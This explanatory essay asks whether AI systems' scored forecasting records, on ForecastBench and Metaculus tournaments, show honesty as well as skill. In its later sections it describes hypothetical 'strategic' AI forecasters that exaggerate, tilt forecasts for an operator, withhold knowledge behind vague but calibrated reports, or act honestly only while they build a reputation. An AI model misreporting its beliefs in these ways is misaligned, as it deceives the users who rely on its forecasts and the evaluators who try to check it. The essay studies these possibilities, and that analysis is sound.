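# Scored forecasting track records as evidence about an AI system's honesty

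## What a forecasting score rewards, and what honesty means here

A forecasting track record is a forecaster's scores on past predictions. Each score measures how close a stated probability came to the outcome. People have competed on such records for years, and AI systems built on large language models now do too. The forecasting platform Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasting programs ("bots") since 2024. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), several AI systems are now statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best records. A strong record is good evidence that a system predicts well. A separate question is whether it is also evidence that the system states what it believes. That question matters most to someone who wants a forecast that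 nobody can check for twenty years.

In its spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus asked bots whether Anthropic, an AI company, would be a designated supply chain risk on May 1, 2026. Each question stayed open for an hour and a half. Metaculus's own bots typically searched the internet for news and then ran a prompt of about thirty lines. Following the prompt, the language model had to write down the time left, the outcome if nothing changed, and one scenario each for No and Yes, then give a probability between 0 and 100%. Each bot did this five times and submitted an aggregate of the answers.

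Suppose one of the bots submitted 70%. (That figure is invented, but the question and its outcome are real.) The question's resolution, as forecasters call its settled outcome, was Yes. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. The bot's score is therefore (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If the answer had been No, its score would have been (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

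Two numbers went into that calculation, the 70% and the outcome. The bot's own opinion of how likely the designation was did not.

### Credence and report, honesty and skill

A forecaster's credence is the probability it assigns to an event, whether or not it says so. The idea comes from Bayesian epistemology, which treats beliefs as probabilities that change with evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (Neyman, 2024) gives the example of a disease that 0.1% of people have. Someone with no other information should put their own chance of having it at 0.1%. If they then test positive, on a test that comes up positive ten times as often in the sick as in the healthy, they should move to about 1%. They could still tell an insurer 0.1%. The probability a forecaster states is its report, and a score can use only the report, not the credence behind it.

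Honesty means reporting one's credence, while skill is the ability to form credences that predict outcomes well. A dishonest forecast can therefore score better than an honest one. *FutureSim* (2026), a benchmark that replays past events to AI agents, uses the Seattle Seahawks' win in Super Bowl LX in February 2026 in a worked example of scoring. Suppose one system gave the Seahawks a credence of 0.15 and reported 0.15. Its report was honest but wrong, so far as one game can show a forecast wrong, and its Brier score is 0.7225 (lower is better). Suppose a second system has a credence of 0.55 but says 0.90 to please a fan who has bet on the team. That report is dishonest, but it scores 0.01, which is better than both the first system's score and the 0.2025 that an honest report of 0.55 would have received.

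Calling an AI system's forecasts honest requires assuming that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the system, so that its reports are honest if they reflect those beliefs. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) makes this assumption openly. It is a substantial assumption, because five runs of one prompt can give five different numbers, and it isn't obvious which of them is the system's credence.

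Developers also change a model's forecasts before submitting them. In the Metaculus tournament of the second quarter of 2025, the developer of the eighth-place bot limited how high or low its forecasts could go, because the model was occasionally overconfident and large misses lost a lot of points. If we treat the language model alone as the forecaster, a capped forecast no longer matches its credence, though no one has lied. It is usually more useful to treat the model and the program around it as a single forecaster, since users deal with the whole system. The capped number may well be the best statement of that system's credence.

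### Two scores, and the difference between calibration and discrimination

The logarithmic score, the main alternative to the Brier score, is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 70% scores ln 0.7 = −0.36 if the event happens and ln 0.3 = −1.20 if it does not. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is zero.

The two scores differ most when a forecast gives the actual outcome a probability near zero. The Brier score can be no worse than 1, but the logarithmic score falls without limit as that probability approaches zero. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained copies of one language model on each of these scores and on three others. To keep the numbers stable, they clipped every probability to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the logarithmic score could not fall below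 about −6.9.

One score on one question tells an observer very little, because a sensible 70% will look bad three times in ten. Over many questions, two qualities become visible. Calibration is agreement between reports and frequencies: of the events that a calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Discrimination is how far the reports separate the events that happen from those that do not. (Statisticians call this second quality "resolution", which is confusing in a field where questions also resolve.)

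A forecaster can be well calibrated without discriminating well, or the reverse. In the test set that Turtel and colleagues used, 28.5% of 965 questions resolved Yes. A forecaster that answered 28.5% to every question would be perfectly calibrated but would not discriminate at all. Its Brier score would be about 0.204, somewhat worse than the model's 0.186 before any training. Its calibration would look just as good even if it knew far more about individual questions than its answers revealed.

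*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) points out that a forecaster who separates Yes from No well can earn a good Brier score while being overconfident, so the score alone does not show that a user can take the probabilities at face value. To measure calibration separately, both teams sort the forecasts into ten bins by stated probability and compare each bin's average probability with the share of events that happened. The log-trained model of Turtel and colleagues had the smallest calibration error (0.043, against 0.057 for the Brier-trained model), while the Brier-trained model discriminated best. The gaps are small and the main comparison rests on one training run per scoring rule, so the ranking may not hold up, but the comparison does show why a single score is not enough to describe a forecaster.

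### Why honesty earns the best expected Brier score

A scoring rule is strictly proper if forecasters always get a better expected score by reporting their actual credence than by reporting any other. The Brier score is strictly proper, and the proof takes a few lines.

Let p be the credence and q the report. The forecaster expects the event to happen with probability p, in which case its score is (1 − q)², and not to happen with probability 1 − p, in which case its score is q². Its expected score is

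p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

which multiplies out to p − 2pq + q². Adding and subtracting p² gives

p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) does not contain q, so the forecaster's report cannot change it. The term (q − p)² is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Since lower is better, the single best report is the credence, p.

A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who reports it honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, where lower is better. If it reports 0.9 instead, its expected score is 0.21 + 0.2² = 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) notes that an unskilled forecaster who says 50% to everything also scores 0.25, so the exaggerating forecaster can expect to do no better than if it knew nothing. The logarithmic score, where higher is better, is also strictly proper, and the same exaggeration lowers its expected value from −0.61 to −0.76.

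On any one question, though, the exaggerated forecast will probably get the better score. The event happens seven times in ten, and then 0.9 scores 0.01 while 0.7 scores 0.09. In the other three cases, 0.9 scores 0.81 and 0.7 scores 0.49. Those larger penalties make exaggeration score worse on average, but it takes many questions to see this.

Without squaring, the score would reward exaggeration. If it were the plain distance between report and outcome, where lower is better, a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 would expect 0.42 from reporting honestly and 0.30 from claiming certainty. A drawback of squaring is that small departures from honesty barely worsen the expected score. A report five points away from the credence adds only 0.05² = 0.0025. One bot maker in the 2025 tournament found that language models generally gave forecasts in steps of 5 or 10 points even when asked for 1% precision.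 The Brier score hardly penalizes that kind of rounding, or a deliberate five-point tilt.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes that the forecaster aims only to maximize its expected score. Developers try to instill this aim through prompts. The evaluation prompt in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains the scoring formula to the model and instructs it, in capitals, to maximize its score. (The model gives both an answer and a confidence q, and loses (1 − q)² if the answer is right and 1 + q² if it is wrong. The extra 1 does not depend on q, so the proof still holds for any given answer.) A prompt in *AlphaBet* (2026) warns the model that a proper scoring rule penalizes both overconfidence and reflexive hedging. Such prompts state the developers' goal but don't show whether the model has adopted it.

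Turtel and colleagues made the score itself the reward in training. They left out a common penalty for drifting away from the original model, reasoning that it would make the model trade forecast quality against something else. They trained the same starting model on the same data with each of five strictly proper scoring rules, yet the resulting models differed in calibration and in how they used the probability scale. The team rightly doesn't treat this as evidence against the theory, because the theorem identifies the best report, and a limited amount of training may not reach it. We also can't tell from these differences whether the models ended up with different credences or only turned credences into reports differently. Such training could also produce a model with goals besides the score, which might then accept a worse score in order to be believed.

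The forecaster must also be unable to affect the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose predictions of stock prices lead people to buy or sell. Such a system could improve its score by making its forecast come true.

The forecaster must also be scored whatever it says, and real tournaments don't always ensure this. One bot maker in the 2025 tournament withheld forecasts on every yes-or-no question where the model put Yes above 50%, because the bot had done badly on such questions in the previous quarter. This backfired, as bots that answered those questions correctly pulled ahead. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability inside the question's stated range, so bots aren't penalized for their worst answers.

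Finally, the forecaster's reward must depend on its score and not on its rank. The score itself can include a comparison with rivals. When Metaculus compares two forecasters on a question that resolves Yes, it takes 100 times the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, which is the same as subtracting one logarithmic score from the other. A forecaster cannot change its rival's score by changing its own report, so honesty is still best. But if there is a prize for finishing first, a contestant may gain from extreme reports, which make both a very good total and a very bad one more likely.

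A strictly proper score guarantees that honest reporting is the participant's best choice, which economists call incentive compatibility, only when all four of these conditions hold. Each of them can fail for an AI system.

### Why a record looks like evidence of honesty

Sincerity is hard to check from outside, so a listener normally has to trust the speaker or know the speaker's mind some other way. A forecasting record seems to avoid this problem. The forecaster commits to a prediction before anyone knows the answer, and afterwards anyone with the list of forecasts and outcomes can calculate the score without trusting the forecaster. Metaculus (2026) stressed the timing when it announced its FutureEval benchmark, saying that a model cannot have learned the answers in training because they do not exist yet. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*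 (2026) makes the point about checking. It contrasts modern forecasters with astrologers and racing tipsters, and says that attaching numbers to predictions makes charlatans easier to weed out.

In the FutureEval announcement, Metaculus engineer Ben Wilson says that people need to know whether they can trust AI forecasts. That can mean knowing that the forecasts are accurate enough to act on, or that the system is not deliberately skewing them. FutureEval measures accuracy, calibration and discrimination, which all bear on the first kind of trust.

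A good forecasting record is stronger evidence of skill than of honesty beyond the scored questions. The proof shows that honest reports earn the best expected scores, so a forecaster with excellent scores has presumably been reporting its credences. People may then treat the record as a signal of broader honesty, where a signal is conduct from which others infer a hidden trait. For example, a shop that refunds any purchase without argument signals that its goods are sound, because a shop with shoddy goods could not afford the refunds. A signal is more informative the harder it is to produce without the trait. A forecaster without skill would find it very hard to keep up a good Brier score over several hundred difficult questions. But a skilled forecaster that would lie only when something larger was at stake could easily report its credence on all the other questions.

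## What the records of AI forecasters show so far

Most of the public evidence on how well AI systems forecast comes from three contests. By late 2026 the best AI systems were roughly level with top human forecasters in ForecastBench and FutureEval, and had won the Metaculus Cup. How much skill these results show depends on who chose the questions, how many there were and which people the systems competed against.

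### ForecastBench and the finding of parity

Software assembles the questions on ForecastBench. Each round has 500, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis of the benchmark's code and data. Half are "market questions", which come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are "dataset questions", which a program generates from templates and public data such as stock prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. For market questions, forecasters usually see a recent market price, which they can copy as their forecast.

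The human record is much smaller and older than the AI record. Thirty-nine superforecasters answered one round of questions in July 2024, and by August 2026 only 57 of their market questions had resolved. The AI systems answered different questions in later rounds, so the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the benchmark, adjusts the scores for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market price's Brier score from the forecaster's. The superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173, slightly better than the market.

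The published leaderboard converts these figures to a scale on which higher is better. A forecaster who always says 50% scores 50 and one with perfect foresight scores 100, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*. In August 2026 the superforecasters scored 75.6 on market questions, and a system from the company Cassi AI scored 76.6.

In its July 2026 announcement, the Forecasting Research Institute compared AI systems with superforecasters on overall score, which gives market and dataset questions equal weight. The comparison for Cassi's system had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 41% of the time. Submissions from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. The tests did not find a difference, but this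 does not show that there is none. The institute said that the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the institute compares AI systems that keep improving with a single snapshot of human performance from two years earlier. The objection is fair, though the company has a commercial interest in making it. Adjusting for difficulty can't show how well the same people would do today, when many forecasters use AI for their own research. The institute acknowledged that its extrapolation becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

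A reader commenting on Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares one model's forecast with the median forecast of a crowd of superforecasters. This also favors the humans, because errors in different directions partly cancel in a median, and most individual members of the crowd would probably do worse. It matters less for Cassi's system, which itself combines forecasts from several models.

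### FutureEval and the professionals' shrinking lead

FutureEval's bot tournaments avoid the problem of the old human baseline because people and bots answer the same questions in the same season. Metaculus chooses the questions. Its *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the spring 2026 tournament, which had 297 scored questions on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to global temperatures. The tournament had 173 bots, and the outside developers who made some of them competed for $50,000. Metaculus' *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* states the basic rule that no human may be in the loop.

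Ten professional forecasters, whom Metaculus selects for their records on its platform, answered 99 of those questions. They had three days for each one and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus combined the professionals' forecasts into one team forecast and did the same for ten leading bots. It picked those bots by their scores on the questions the professionals had not answered. Picking them by their scores on the shared questions would have favored bots that happened to be lucky on those questions.

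The table gives the bot team's average score against the professionals for each season in which the two were compared. Zero means they performed equally, and a negative score means the professionals did better. The summer 2026 figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026).

| Season | Bot team's score | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval: −21.8 to −0.7 |
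| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval: −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval: −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval: −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval: −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

The score is 100 times the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so it can be converted back to that ratio. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did, and a score of −0.26 means they typically gave it about 0.25% less.

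The professionals led in all six seasons, but neither of the 2026 leads is statistically significant. The bots' apparent decline in 2025 may be partly due to a change in the questions. Metaculus notes that the 2024 seasons had only yes-or-no questions, and that the professionals' lead tends to be larger on the numeric and multiple-choice questions it added later. In spring 2026, when the two groups nearly tied, the professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins.

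Only the best bots nearly match the professionals. In summer 2026, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against them. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot that summer, down from nine in spring.

### Specialized systems and plain models

Most of the systems at the top of these tables run language models inside more elaborate programs than Metaculus's own bots, which use a single search and a short prompt. GreeneiBot2, which won the spring 2026 bot tournament, runs several research tools in parallel, including one that takes screenshots of the web pages that will settle a question.

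The results of Metaculus's own simple bots show how much the elaborate programs built around models have come to matter. One of these bots won the tournament in the first quarter of 2025, but the best of them came 18th in spring 2026. On a separate leaderboard for models without such programs, Metaculus's *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* listed Claude Opus 5 as the top model in November 2026, with a score of 15.92. Two higher entries, at 34.15 and 24.43, appear to be the human baselines.

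*The AI Forecasting Agenda*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post from the same month, estimates that plain models are about six months behind the specialized systems, a shorter lag than those figures might suggest. Still, someone who asks a chatbot a question is not consulting the forecaster that matched the professionals, even if both use the same model.

A system can also change during the period its record covers. Metaculus allows developers to change their bots' models and prompts during a season, although it left its own bots unchanged. A bot's final score can therefore be an average over several different forecasters.

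### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to a much wider group. It runs three times a year, for four months each time, and Metaculus planned to add about four questions a week, some of them suggested by users. Forecasters can revise their answers while a question is open, and the score averages their accuracy over time. Someone who spots news early and updates at once therefore gets more credit than someone who reaches the same probability a week later. The prize pool is $5,000, but Metaculus (2026) does not let bots share in it.

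On September 5, 2026, an AI system won the Cup for the first time. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Jeffrey Liang built the winning bot and estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. It finished ahead of entries from four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The win is consistent with the professionals' narrow lead in FutureEval over the same summer, because the two contests test different things. People who enter the Cup are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. The Cup also rewards constant attention, which a machine can easily maintain. A forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen says in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that the company's system read election results in Amharic for one question and watched Vatican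 newsletters for another. He nonetheless compares these tournament results to exhibition matches rather than stringent head-to-head contests.

### How much luck remains

A Cup season has only about fifty questions, as the blogger Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. He compared the spring 2026 top ten with the interim standings in early July, when the summer season was still running. Of the humans in the spring top ten, only two were in the top ten again. Two AI systems also repeated, but a third, Preseen-Chestnut, had dropped to 40th. (These were not the final standings, so the number of repeats may have changed by September.)

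Among several hundred equally matched entrants, chance alone would produce fewer than one repeat on average, so four is more than chance would explain. But many people who enter a contest answer few of its questions. If only fifty entrants were seriously competing, chance alone would put two of the top ten there again on average. The four repeats suggest that skill matters, but they don't show that the order of finish closely reflects it.

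An invented example shows why. Suppose each of a season's 50 questions has a 70% chance of resolving Yes, independently of the others. One forecaster always reports 70%, and a less skilled one always reports 60%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.21 and 0.22, respectively. The better forecaster gains 0.07 on its rival for each question that resolves Yes and loses 0.13 for each that resolves No, so it wins the season if at least 33 questions resolve Yes. The expected number is 35, but there is about a 22% chance that 32 or fewer will resolve Yes and the worse forecaster will win. With 300 questions, the worse forecaster's chance of winning falls to about 3%.

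Real forecasting questions are not independent. Several questions about one war or election may depend on the same event, so fifty questions can provide much less information than fifty separate tests. Metaculus gives some questions less weight in the FutureEval tournament to account for this.

Even the larger tournament's results don't reliably rank its leaders. The top ten bots in spring 2026 had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, where zero is average accuracy for the field, and the typical confidence interval was about 8.5 points wide. Metaculus concluded that none of the ten was clearly ahead of the others. A high place is therefore evidence only that a system is among the better forecasters. That evidence is stronger when the same system also does well elsewhere. Liang's bot, for example, was leading Metaculus's AI-only tournament when it won the Cup.

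Trading profits are harder to interpret than tournament scores, because tournaments also publish the losers' results. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in the market's history. Luck alone seems an unlikely explanation, but journalists write about such traders because they won, and readers don't learn how the many people who tried something similar did.

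### Why a live record is worth more than a backtest

Live contests are slow, so developers also use backtests, in which a system forecasts past events using only information from before the outcome. Developers can rerun the same questions after every change to a prompt or data source, whereas a human forecaster would remember the answers. This makes backtests useful for building a system, but they are less convincing as proof that it can forecast.

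The main danger in a backtest is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster. A model may have learned the answer from training data that included news from after the event. Search can also leak the answer, because a web page with an old date may have a newer paragraph or a sidebar of later headlines. The selection of questions can reveal answers too. Suppose a developer in 2026 collects only questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether a company will go bankrupt by 2030. That question can have resolved before its deadline only if the company went bankrupt.

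A backtest can favor newer models even when no outcomes leak. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, ran a backtest on events from spring 2026 and looked for signs that Claude Opus 5 already knew what would happen. A sample of the model's search queries contained no terms that became relevant only later. But the company could not rule out that Opus 5 benefited from training that ended closer to the events than some rivals' training did, since knowing more of the period's news would help it direct its research more precisely. Such knowledge does help with forecasting, but it makes a comparison with an older model misleading.

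Leakage also undermines a backtest as evidence about honesty. If a model has already learned that an event happened, its credence is close to 100%, and a tester who tells it to answer as though it were still the previous year is asking for something other than that credence. An answer of 60% follows the instruction correctly but doesn't report what the model believes, while an answer of 99% matches its credence and gets an excellent score without showing any forecasting skill.

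Leakage can't happen in a live contest, because the outcome is still unknown. Live scores have their own bias, because questions with short deadlines resolve first and make up most of the early record. Still, a modest live record is better evidence that a system can predict unknown events than an impressive backtest is.

### Accuracy is what the contests claim to measure

The organizers describe their contests in terms of skill. Metaculus says that FutureEval measures "forecasting accuracy", and its competition rules refer to participants' forecasting and reasoning skills. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, describes ForecastBench as a benchmark of forecasting ability. Neither organization claims in these descriptions that the tests measure honesty.

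The closest thing to such a claim is on a Metaculus page for people entering the Cup, where Metaculus credits forecasters who turn out to be wrong with having at least been willing to say "what they actually believed". In the same passage, Metaculus describes its purpose as letting people make forecasts and check whether they were accurate. The Cup's score measures only accuracy. Bots in FutureEval must also post an explanation with each forecast, which might help an observer judge sincerity, but their score depends only on the forecast.

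Alexander goes further than the organizers, arguing that AI forecasters, unlike traders on prediction markets, are not after anyone's money, so people need not treat them as adversaries and can even ask them for forecasts that nobody will be able to grade. He may be right about current systems, but the contests can't confirm it, because all their scores come from graded questions.

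## Why a good record shows skill more readily than honesty

Excellent Brier scores don't establish that a forecaster is honest, even though honest reports earn the best expected scores. An observer sees only the reports and the outcomes, and a dishonest forecaster could often have produced the same reports.

### A mistake and a lie can score alike

An example question in Turtel and colleagues' dataset is whether André Ventura would win the Portuguese presidential runoff on February 8, 2026. Suppose two systems both report 30%. One has a credence of 30% because it mistakenly gave too much weight to a few favorable polls. The other has a credence of 10% but dishonestly reports 30% because its operator wants the race to look close. Both score 0.09 if Ventura loses and 0.49 if he wins.

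Asking more questions doesn't help distinguish the two systems. Suppose both go on in the same way for several hundred questions, and the events they put at 30% happen 10% of the time. An observer can tell from either record that the forecasts are miscalibrated, but not whether the system's credences are wrong or it misreports them.

The dishonest system reports probabilities 0.2 away from its credences, so it expects a Brier score penalty of 0.2² = 0.04 per question for misreporting. The mistaken system reports its actual credences and expects no such penalty, but it loses the same 0.04 because those credences are off by 0.2. A track record measures the gap between reports and the frequencies of outcomes. This equals the gap between reports and credences only if the credences match the frequencies, which an outsider can't check.

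Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that two explanations fit the data equally well and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Analyzing the scores in more detail doesn't solve it. For example, Turtel and colleagues estimated how much each of their trained models had improved through less bias, more information or less noise. In such an analysis, a deliberate tilt toward Yes and sincere optimism would both count as bias.

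### Four kinds of forecaster

A Bayesian example shows how much a good record should change an observer's beliefs. A forecaster is strategic if it reports whatever best serves its goals, whether or not that is its credence. Suppose an AI system is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled and, independently, equally likely to be honest or strategic. Each of the four combinations then has a probability of 0.25.

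Suppose also that any skilled system has a 0.8 chance of earning a good record over a season, and any unskilled system a 0.05 chance. (All these numbers are invented.) The overall chance of a good record is the average of the two, 0.425. An observer who sees a good record should raise the probability that the system is skilled from 0.50 to 0.40/0.425, or 0.94. The probability that it is honest stays at 0.50.

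A good record is stronger evidence of skill than of honesty because it is 16 times as likely from a skilled system as from an unskilled one, but equally likely from a strategic system and an honest one.

Now suppose that skilled strategic systems distort some of their scored forecasts, which cuts their chance of a good record from 0.8 to 0.6. The table shows what the observer should believe after a good record in each case.

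| Type of system | Before the record | After, if strategic systems don't distort scored forecasts | After, if they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled and honest | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Skilled and strategic | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Unskilled and honest | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Unskilled and strategic | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

If strategic systems distort their forecasts, one good season raises the probability of honesty, but only to about 0.57. Five good seasons in a row raise it to about 0.81, if luck in one season is independent of luck in the next. Without distortion, the probability stays at 0.50 however many good seasons there are. A long record therefore helps only if strategic systems keep lowering their scores by distorting forecasts, which a system that behaves well while it builds a reputation doesn't do.

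The assumption that skill and honesty are independent also matters. Jain and Perchet (2024), in *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, model an expert with her own interests whose client checks her calibration. They find that knowledge is valuable to her because it lets her gain more from strategic forecasting. If the same is true of AI systems, an observer might initially think that 40% of skilled systems are honest and 60% of unskilled ones. A good record would then lower the probability of honesty from 0.50 to 0.41. Someone who believes that the developers of skilled systems also take more care over honesty could swap the two percentages, and the same record would raise the probability to 0.59. The record is informative about skill in both cases, but whether it raises or lowers the probability of honesty depends on the observer's prior opinion about how the two traits are related.

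### When a record would separate honest systems from strategic ones

Economists hold that conduct reveals a hidden trait when it is harder for people who lack the trait. In Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market, employers cannot observe ability, and a degree is informative only because less able applicants find studying harder. The sociologist Diego Gambetta, who studied how taxi drivers judge which passengers are safe, applied the same condition to mimics. A sign of trustworthiness is worth little if a robber can easily copy it.

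For a forecasting record, let V be what a forecaster gains from being believed later on. Let c be what an honest forecaster pays, in research and computing, to earn a good record. A skilled strategic forecaster pays the same c, and it also gives up whatever it could have gained by lying on the scored questions. Call that loss L. Honest forecasters will find the record worth earning if c is less than V, and strategic ones will not if c + L is more than V. A record separates the two types only if both conditions hold:

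c < V < c + L

If a good reputation is worth 100 and the research costs 20, the strategic forecaster must have given up lies worth more than 80. The value of those lies, L, has to be even larger if a strategic forecaster expects to gain more from being believed than an honest one does. On most tournament questions L is probably close to zero, since few forecasters have anything to gain from being believed apart from their score.

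Skill meets the condition much more easily, because an unskilled forecaster can hardly buy a good record at any price.

*A Nonmanipulable Test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) describes a contract that uses such a difference in cost. A tester, Alice, offers to pay an expert, Bob, for a theory of how some events will unfold, with a penalty if her test later rejects the theory. Suppose the payment is worth 10 to Bob and the penalty costs him 20. If the test rejects a correct theory only 5% of the time, a knowledgeable Bob expects to gain 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 9, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob who thinks he will fail 95% of the time expects to lose 9, so he declines. Alice can therefore learn whether Bob is informed by seeing whether he signs.

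The contract does not separate honest experts from dishonest ones. A knowledgeable Bob who intends to lie to Alice next year about something the contract does not cover would sign it as readily as an honest Bob. The contract also fails as a test of knowledge if Bob can find a way to pass without knowing anything.

### Hiding knowledge while staying calibrated

The distortions discussed so far make reports wrong on average. A forecaster can also be dishonest by being vague, and its calibration may still be perfect.

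The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split an average Brier score into three parts. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, a benchmark for AI forecasters on prediction-market questions, set out the formula. Sort the forecasts into groups by stated probability, and then

Brier score = base-rate uncertainty + calibration error − discrimination

Base-rate uncertainty is b(1 − b), where b is the share of all events that happened. It depends only on the questions and is largest, at 0.25, when half the events happen. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. Discrimination is the average squared gap between each group's share and b. The split into these three terms is exact when all forecasts in a group state the same probability.

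Suppose a forecaster has a credence of 0.9 on half its questions and 0.1 on the other half, and these credences are right. If it reports them, its calibration error is zero and its discrimination is 0.4² = 0.16, so its Brier score is 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09. If it instead answers 0.5 to every question, its calibration error is still zero because half of the events happen, but its discrimination falls to zero and its Brier score rises to 0.25.

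Each of those reports is 40 points away from the forecaster's credence, yet the record is the same as that of an honest forecaster who had no idea what would happen. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov found that AI agents whose forecasts tracked the market did worse mainly because of weak discrimination. Those agents very likely lacked information, but an agent that had information and withheld it would get the same score.

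Jain and Perchet give an example in which vague forecasts pass a calibration test and exaggerated ones fail. Each day's weather has an 80% chance of matching the previous day's. The forecaster knows this, so its honest forecast of rain is 80% after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. Jain and Perchet list ten days of weather with three possible sets of forecasts, and apply a test that allows only a small average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies. The test results in the table are theirs, and the scores follow from the forecasts and the weather.

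| Forecasts of rain | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score | Calibration test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest: 80% or 20% | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 | Pass |
| Vague: 60% or 40% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.24 | Pass |
| Exaggerated: 100% or 0% | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 | Fail |

The two measures rank the dishonest forecasters in opposite order. The vague forecaster passes the calibration test but has the worst Brier score, while the exaggerating forecaster fails the test but has a better Brier score. Honest forecasts do best on both measures, but someone who saw only one dishonest record would not know what the honest forecasts would have been.

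The forecaster produces the vague forecasts by giving the same forecast on days when its credences differ. For example, it can say 60% on two thirds of the days when its credence is 80% and on one third of the days when its credence is 20%. The average chance of rain on those days is then 60%. Jain and Perchet prove that an expert who stays calibrated in the long run can depart from its credences only by this kind of mixing. It can report the average of its credences across different days, but it can't make its forecasts more extreme overall than its credences. Their proof assumes an expert who knows the true probabilities, a process whose long-run frequencies settle down, and a client who takes forecasts at face value as long as the expert keeps passing the calibration test. Their result about the expert's best strategy also assumes a heavy penalty for failing the test.

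Mixing can involve individual lies that are much worse than vagueness. In another of their examples, a financial platform forecasts whether the market will be up, and its honest forecasts would be 95% or 5%. The platform benefits from looking precise, but also from users spending time on it, which vague forecasts encourage. With suitable weights on these two aims, the calibrated strategy that serves it best is to say only 85% or 15%. When its credence is 95%, it says 85% eight times out of nine and 15% otherwise. A user who relies on one of those 15% forecasts is badly misled, but the platform is still calibrated, because the market is up on 15% of all the days for which it says 15%.

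### Passing a test without knowing anything

A series of theorems shows that calibration is also weak evidence of skill. The research began with the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 proposal that a test should not fail a true expert. A calibration test meets this requirement, because someone who reports the true probabilities will be calibrated in the long run. But Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that someone who knows nothing can also be calibrated, whatever the outcomes are.

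Forecasting can be modeled as a game against an opponent who picks the weather. A forecaster who follows a fixed rule loses, because the opponent can make it rain whenever the rule gives a chance of rain below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. The forecaster wins by choosing reports partly at random, so that the opponent can't know the next one in advance.

A later and simpler method, called forecast-hedging, shows why randomness helps. Suppose the days labeled 40% have included three more rainy days than that label implies, and the days labeled 50% have included three fewer. The forecaster tosses a coin to choose between these two labels for tomorrow. If it rains, the 40% label would add to the surplus and the 50% label would reduce the shortfall. If it stays dry, the effects reverse. In either case they nearly cancel on average, and the remaining error shrinks as the labels get closer together.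 Unless a label is already exactly right, some neighboring pair like this always exists, because days labeled 0% can never include too few rainy days and days labeled 100% can never include too many.

A forecaster that uses this method is calibrated even though its reports have nothing to do with its credences, so good calibration alone doesn't guarantee skill or honesty.

Other researchers extended the result well beyond calibration. According to *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (2019), Sandroni showed that no error-free test is immune to forecasters who choose their predictions at random in this way. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) add in *Manipulability of Future‐Independent Tests* that an ignorant forecaster cannot pass some tests, but that those tests must use predictions contingent on data that nobody has yet. The forecaster would have to state in advance what it would predict tomorrow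 if it rained today, what it would predict if it did not, and so on for every possible history. Forecasting contests don't collect these conditional predictions, only one forecast for each question that comes up.

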